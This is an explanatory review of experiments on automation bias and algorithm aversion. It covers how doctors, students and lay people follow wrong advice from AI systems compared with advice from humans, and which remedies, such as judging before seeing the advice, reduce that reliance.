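| The same wrong advice from a person | The effect of the advice coming from a machine |

The Pakistani trial made only the first comparison, the aneurysm experiment made the second, and *Do as AI say* made the third. In that last study, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice, regardless of its stated source.

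The objection is right about what the trial's title claims, but the result matters just as much to a hospital. If a chatbot and a colleague mislead doctors equally, the hospital still has to worry about how often the chatbot is wrong, but it has no reason to think that replacing the chatbot with an equally fallible colleague would help.

### People who stop saying "I don't know"

Most of these experiments measure whether people answer correctly. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people answer at all. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People write little about such details online, and the language model that supplied the advice was almost always wrong. Participants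 could always decline to answer.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was similar in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically and the figures were 35% and 1%.

AI access also made participants less accurate. Across the three later experiments, those with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have led people to answer many questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right. This is firmer evidence of harm than the radiologists' results, because the comparison group here had no advice at all. In one experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it.

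Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, participants without AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. Participants with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of about 36 cents.

At these stakes, answering gains money on average when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If they thought their chance of being right was roughly that high, answering was a sensible bet, and their mistake was overestimating the AI's accuracy. They had not been told that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. A chatbot that reliably summarises a film's plot may be useless for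 identifying the colour of a turtle in it, and few people would have had reason to know that. Newer models often got most of these questions right.

Marcoccia and colleagues concede that following AI advice is usually rational, so they used questions on which the advice was nearly always wrong. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. With mostly correct advice, saying it less often might be an improvement.

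### When the evidence contradicts the machine

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) examined whether physicians would correct a mistaken belief about an AI system after seeing results. Each of 223 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels meant nothing, because both groups were equally likely to recover. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

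In the first experiment, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The 105 physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. That difference alone left about five more patients ill per physician. The physicians later rated the drug from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

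In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Believing that the useless drug worked is harder to excuse than believing that the labels meant something. To discover that the labels were meaningless, a typical physician in the first experiment had to compare about 27 treated patients from one group with about 17 from the other. With so few patients, even identical recovery rates leave a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way, so the evidence could not rule out a moderate difference in sensitivity. In the second experiment, the results across all 60 patients were evidence against any effect larger than about 23 points,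 and both ratings were far higher.

But the AI may not have caused that second mistake. People often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened anyway, and no group treated patients without labels. The labels do explain the 20-point difference between the two ratings. That difference may not depend on the labels coming from an AI, since Vinas and colleagues earlier found the same pattern among members of the public in a version that didn't describe the classification as AI-based.

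The physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher were not detectably more influenced by the labels. Asking doctors how much they trust a tool may therefore be a poor way to measure how much they rely on it. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. Hospitals train doctors to follow established classifications unless they have strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease.

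Such experiments remove most of what a doctor would normally use to check a machine, such as the patient's history. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where the researchers looked for signs that physicians were adopting the chatbot's assessments. They detected no systematic difference between the notes of physicians who had its help and those who didn't, either overall or in the sections on diagnosis, tests and treatment. This is some evidence that doctors don't simply copy a chatbot, but it doesn't show what they do when the chatbot is wrong, because occasional copied errors might be too rare to change the notes as a whole.

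### Remedies that researchers have tested

Evidence that training reduces automation bias is mixed. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken the course on AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Because no untrained physicians took part, the trial can't show whether the course reduced this effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared different instructions in an experiment with simulated flight tasks. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is plausible because a missing warning, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a trained person nothing to question.

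They also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, perhaps because the same faulty display misled both crew members.

Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat in the film experiments. With this incentive, participants asked for AI advice less often, and the share of questions they got right with AI available rose from 10% to 17% in one experiment and from 7% to 14% in another. They still did worse than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people held accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors of commission.

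Dratsch suggests that tools should show how confident they are and that users should learn how the tools reason, according to RSNA, but his team did not test either idea. The used-car experiment did test explanations, and found that they made people more willing to accept advice but not noticeably better at spotting errors. With explanations, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance.

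Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has produced the most promising result. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Half the AI recommendations were right and half contained a plausible error. One group recorded its own answer first, then saw the recommendation and gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation from the start.

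| Final answers | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right, after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right, after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

A third group worked without AI. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had made their own judgment before seeing it did about as well as this group, while those who had seen the advice first did worse. Judging first therefore seems to have removed most of the harm from bad advice.

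The main uncertainty is how much judging first reduces the benefit of good advice, since people who have committed to an answer may be slow to abandon it. The observed loss was only one percentage point. If that is accurate, judging first improves results whenever the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the experiment was too small to exclude a loss of around 12 points, in which case the AI would have to be wrong about 43% of the time before judging first was worthwhile. For a tool that misreads 4% of scans, even the smaller loss would slightly outweigh the gain, unless the tool's rare errors did much more harm than the other mistakes.

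The procedure may also work differently for radiologists, who have more expertise than trainee teachers and read many more cases. A radiologist who reads every scan fully before looking at the tool's answer saves little time by using the tool, so a hospital that bought it to shorten waiting lists might use the procedure only for scans on which a mistake would do the most harm.

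## Do people follow wrong machines more than wrong humans

The Pakistani trial couldn't show whether ChatGPT's wrong suggestions misled physicians more than a colleague's would have. The two best-known papers comparing advice from machines with advice from people seem to contradict each other. In one, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes abandoned it for a worse human forecaster. In the other, people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

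### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants read details from business students' applications and predicted how well each student had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was an earlier participant.

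Before choosing, participants saw results from 10 or 15 practice cases for the model, the person, both or neither. The model did better in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in predictions about the students and almost twice as large in predictions about the states. Yet in all four studies that compared these groups, participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing the person's results did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person. Participants in these studies judged the same model they had seen make errors, while those in the benefits experiments judged a different algorithm.

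Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first study, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.70, and those who had seen only their own rated it at 2.47. This second difference could be due to chance.

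It was reasonable for participants to lose confidence in the model, since its predictions for the students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, which may well have been worse than they expected. But choosing the person was a mistake, especially for participants who had seen both sets of results, since 83% of them had seen the model do better. Some may not have noticed, because the person's average error in the first study was only 3.5 percentiles larger than the model's. The difference was hard to overlook with the states, where the person was off by about eight places and the model by about four.

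Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, hears an estimate of 163, and changes her guess to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, or 45% of the way. Everyone doing a task received the same advice, but some read that it came from other people and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

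| Task | Participants | Weight given to an algorithm's advice | Weight given to other people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 38% | 26% |

In another experiment, 39 of the 52 participants who could choose their adviser picked an algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating task, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

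The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the person. People in both papers started out favouring the algorithm, and only Dietvorst later showed them its errors. The advice in Logg's experiments was good, so following it more was the better choice, but the participants could not know that. If the estimate of the man's weight had been 20 pounds too high, someone who started with the right answer would have ended up 9 pounds too high after hearing it from an algorithm and 6 pounds too high after hearing it from people.

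The term "algorithm aversion" adds to the confusion. According to *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), researchers use it when people reject an algorithm that is better than a human, when nobody knows which is better, and even when the human is better. Rejecting the algorithm is clearly a mistake only in the first case.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

One explanation for both findings is that many people expect automation to be perfect, an idea that goes back to work by Dzindolet and colleagues and by Madhavan and Wiegmann. Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021), in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, describe two opposite effects this expectation can have. Some people don't question a machine's answers and make little of any errors they see. Others stop expecting perfection once they see an error,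 and then hold that error against the machine more than they would against a person.

High expectations can produce the second effect without any prejudice against machines. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a new scan reader is excellent, with an error rate of 1%, and gives a 10% chance that it is poor, with an error rate of 30%. She is also 90% sure that a new colleague is competent, with an error rate of 10%, and gives a 10% chance that he is poor, again with a rate of 30%. Then she sees each of them misread one ordinary scan:

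| | Error rate she expects at first | Error rate she expects after one error |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | 3.9% | 23% |
| Colleague | 12% | 15% |

She would have followed the tool over her colleague before the errors and should follow her colleague after them, and her reasoning is sound both times. Her mistake, if she made one, was being so sure at the start that the tool was excellent. The same explanation can't excuse Dietvorst's participants who saw both records and bet on the worse one, because by then they had better evidence than their first impressions.

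The explanation's weakness is that it fits almost any result. Researchers can say that an error destroyed people's expectation if they abandon the machine, or that the expectation survived if they keep using it. The explanation yields a definite prediction only when researchers also know something else, such as whether people noticed the error.

Fenneman and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests why averages can mislead here. Participants decided each round whether to invest in funds run by people and by algorithms, which earned nearly identical returns. Participants differed in how well they expected algorithms to do compared with people, and in how high an algorithm's expected return had to be before they would invest. These differences were unrelated, so someone could expect an algorithm to do well and still hold it to a higher standard than a person. Participants whose first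 fund manager was an algorithm tended to hold algorithms to a lower standard.

### Arguing with a model or with a person

Dietvorst and Logg studied forecasts and single numbers, but chatbots also explain their answers and respond to objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people in conversation. In one experiment, 263 American adults answered two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each participant then had five text conversations with "an advisor", either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers had assigned the advisor an answer to argue for, right or wrong. After each conversation, the participant answered again and learned the correct answer.

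Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, the figures were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for human advisers.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer either every time or twice. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation:

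| | GPT-5 | Another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser had been right four times out of four | 90% | 51% |
| Adviser had been right two times out of four | 55% | 45% |
| Adviser was now arguing for the right answer | 78% | 65% |
| Adviser was now arguing for the wrong answer | 63% | 33% |

The last row is the most relevant to this question. Participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one almost twice as often when GPT-5 argued for it as when a human did. Each figure comes from 60 to 70 conversations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

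Being right helped the human advisers by 32 percentage points and GPT-5 by 15, though the GPT-5 effect narrowly missed statistical significance. This suggests that people are worse at telling good arguments from bad ones when they come from a model rather than a human, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

In that fifth conversation, participants benefited more from talking to a person than to GPT-5. Half of them had started with the right answer. Based on the figures in the table, about 66% were right after talking to a person and about 58% after talking to GPT-5. This result depends on the adviser being wrong half the time, because following a model more readily than a person is a fault only if the model is wrong often enough. If participants kept switching at the same rates and the advisers were right in more than about 70% of disagreements, those who talked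 to GPT-5 would do better.

In the same experiment, errors reduced agreement with GPT-5 more than agreement with human advisers, which is a version of Dietvorst's result. Among participants whose adviser had a mixed record, agreement with GPT-5 fell from 74% in first conversations where they disagreed to 55% in the fifth, while agreement with human advisers fell from 50% to 45%. But GPT-5 had started so far ahead that after two errors, participants still agreed with it about as often as with a person who had made none.

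### Who the human advisers were

The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of physics or probability. They had to defend an answer the researchers assigned, which differed from their own choice in 48% of conversations. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One argued that the helium in a balloon lets it defy gravity. A participant who learned that such an adviser had been right four times might reasonably attribute it to luck, which may be why a perfect record helped the human advisers so little.

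Many human advisers were also bad at defending something they didn't believe. They persuaded 26% of participants when they argued for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves, and 43% when the wrong answer was their own choice. The second figure is closer to what happens when a person makes an honest mistake, and it reduces the gap with GPT-5 from 30 points to 20. But it comes from only about 30 conversations, and GPT-5 was also told which answer to defend. Nobody knows whether a model is equally convincing when it gets something wrong unprompted.

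GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as people's, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a machine, but 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 recognised it as one. So the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing that an adviser is an AI from that of longer, more technical arguments. Jones and colleagues also didn't pay participants for right answers, which left them little reason to resist.

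### When nobody says who was right

In daily life, people seldom learn immediately whether advice was right. Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in three experiments with American students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, none of which included human advisers. The third, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the model. In the last conversation, it argued against the correct answer that the student had been most confident in, at 95% on average.

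| The model's record in the first four conversations | Switched to its wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to its wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied far less on the model that had always been wrong. Without it, they gave up a correct answer 48% of the time for a model that had been wrong in every earlier conversation. The difference between 48% and 38% could be chance, so the bad record had no clear effect on how persuasive the model was. In the second experiment, where the last question was one students were unsure about, those without feedback agreed with an always-wrong model 89% of the time and an always-right one 90% of the time.

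The students noticed some of the errors. In the third experiment's first four conversations without feedback, when the model disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They doubted some of its claims without coming to doubt the model itself. Even with feedback, students could rate the model as unreliable and still follow it. In the first experiment, students who had learned that the model was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but took its side on 61% of the final questions, about which they were unsure.

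Feedback helps explain the puzzle about perfect automation. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every forecast, so they could not miss the model's errors. People who get no feedback can keep believing that a machine is excellent. The same could be true of a human adviser, and these three experiments don't show whether students would have followed a person who was always wrong for as long.

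### The same advice under two labels

Physicians in *Do as AI say* often accepted wrong advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. The 265 participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read chest X-rays less often. Each reviewed eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, two of which were given wrong suggestions. Human experts prepared all the suggestions, but half the physicians were told they came from an AI and half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

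The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of the label. Physicians also varied widely in how well they resisted the wrong suggestions. Among radiologists, 28% got both misleading cases wrong and 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. Some physicians would have missed these diagnoses without any advice, since the hardest cases were difficult even with correct suggestions.

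The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, yet they relied on it just as much. In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians instead rated AI advice above advice from a human radiologist. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it didn't test whether physicians follow an AI's errors more than a human's.

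A set of experiments in the Netherlands had a similar result. Citizens, and later 1,345 civil servants, saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Neither group was more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Citizens did tend to accept unfavourable predictions from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not, perhaps because they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits.

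### Errors over several weeks

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, followed 401 participants for 18 days as they made financial predictions with advice from a person or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, participants used the algorithm's advice less than the person's, although both were equally inaccurate.

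Chacon and colleagues found that the penalty for inaccurate algorithms was logarithmic, meaning it grew quickly at first and then levelled off. If it followed such a curve exactly, it would grow as much between the first and second days as between the eighth and sixteenth. A company that releases an inaccurate tool may therefore lose most of its users' confidence in the first few days, before it has had time to fix the tool.

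This is the clearest evidence that people sometimes follow a wrong machine less than a wrong human. But it comes from financial predictions, which people could presumably check against how the market had moved. A user who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract has no such outcome to compare the summary with.

### Which source people are used to

People may also forgive errors more easily when they come from the person or algorithm that normally does the job. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this on 1,199 Americans with two invented cases. In one, a college tested its admissions process on 100 former applicants, and the process missed 16 of the 30 who had failed to graduate. In the other, a factory's quality check missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers. Some participants read that a person had made these errors, and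 others that an algorithm had. The study also varied which of the two was presented as the usual method, described as ten years old, used by 85% of the industry and essential to the system.

Participants then recommended either a person or an algorithm for future use. The table shows how often they recommended the one that had just erred:

| Case and usual method | Person erred | Algorithm erred |
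|---|---|---|
| Admissions, usually by people | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, usually by algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Speaker checks, usually by people | 48% | 6% |
| Speaker checks, usually by algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When people normally did the work, participants were far more forgiving of a person than of an algorithm. When an algorithm normally did it, this difference disappeared in one case and reversed in the other. Ratings of the errors' seriousness changed less. Participants still judged the algorithm more harshly, but the gap shrank by about 60% in the admissions case and two-thirds in the speaker case. Sunstein and Gaffe list "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger reaction to an algorithm's error than to a person's, among the causes of algorithm aversion. These results suggest that much of this asymmetry is a preference for the familiar method.

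Tariq and colleagues treat the preference as a bias, but some of it could be sensible, because replacing a method that the whole system depends on is expensive, and a method that 85% of an industry uses probably works tolerably well. The cases were also hypothetical. But if the finding holds for real decisions, results from 2015 may be a poor guide to how people now treat chatbots. Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. For many of them, asking a chatbot rather than a person may already be the usual way to get an answer.

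### Why the results differ

Logg and *Do as AI say* changed only the label on the advice, which had a moderate effect on lay people's guesses and no detectable effect on physicians' diagnoses. Jones's comparison also changed the advice itself, which probably explains most of the difference between GPT-5 and the human advisers.

Two of Jones's other results support this. In the third experiment, some students had no conversation and saw only a message in which "the LLM Assistant" stated an answer. They switched to it 17% of the time, compared with 42% after a conversation. In the experiment with human advisers, 53% of the participants who had talked to a person thought they had talked to an AI. They switched to the adviser's answer about as often as those who knew it was a person (51% and 47%). The researchers hadn't assigned these beliefs at random, but if people simply deferred to anything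 they took for an AI, the gap should have been larger.

Lay people usually begin by favouring the machine, as they did in Logg's experiments, in Jones's first conversations, and among Dietvorst's participants who had seen no forecasts. If they then see it make errors, they tend to lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person. Whether they end up relying on it less than on a person depends on how strongly they favoured it at first. In Dietvorst's studies they came to favour the human, while in Jones's they still favoured the machine. Logg and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it err.

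Some apparent aversion to algorithms is confidence in one's own judgement. In most of Dietvorst's studies, participants chose between the model's judgement and their own. They seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's judgement, though this compares separate studies. Logg and colleagues also found that people preferred an algorithm less strongly when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

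The quality of the human adviser probably matters too. In Logg's and Jones's experiments, the other adviser was an ordinary participant, and people favoured the machine. In the studies with physicians and civil servants, the other source was an expert, and the machine had no advantage. People may simply follow whichever adviser is more likely to be right. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) supports this idea. Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed an earlier study whose published conclusion was that patients always prefer a human doctor. They found that patients preferred the doctor only when the doctor and the AI had equally good records. When patients knew that the AI's record was better, they preferred the AI.

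*In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many became more favourable to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference.

The patient who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen is in the situation where Jones's students did worst. She is unsure of the answer, she reads a fluent explanation, and she may never learn whether it was right unless she falls ill. She might find a pharmacist's mistake just as hard to spot. None of these experiments compared a chatbot's explanation with one an expert gave in conversation, so they don't show which she would be more likely to believe when it was wrong.
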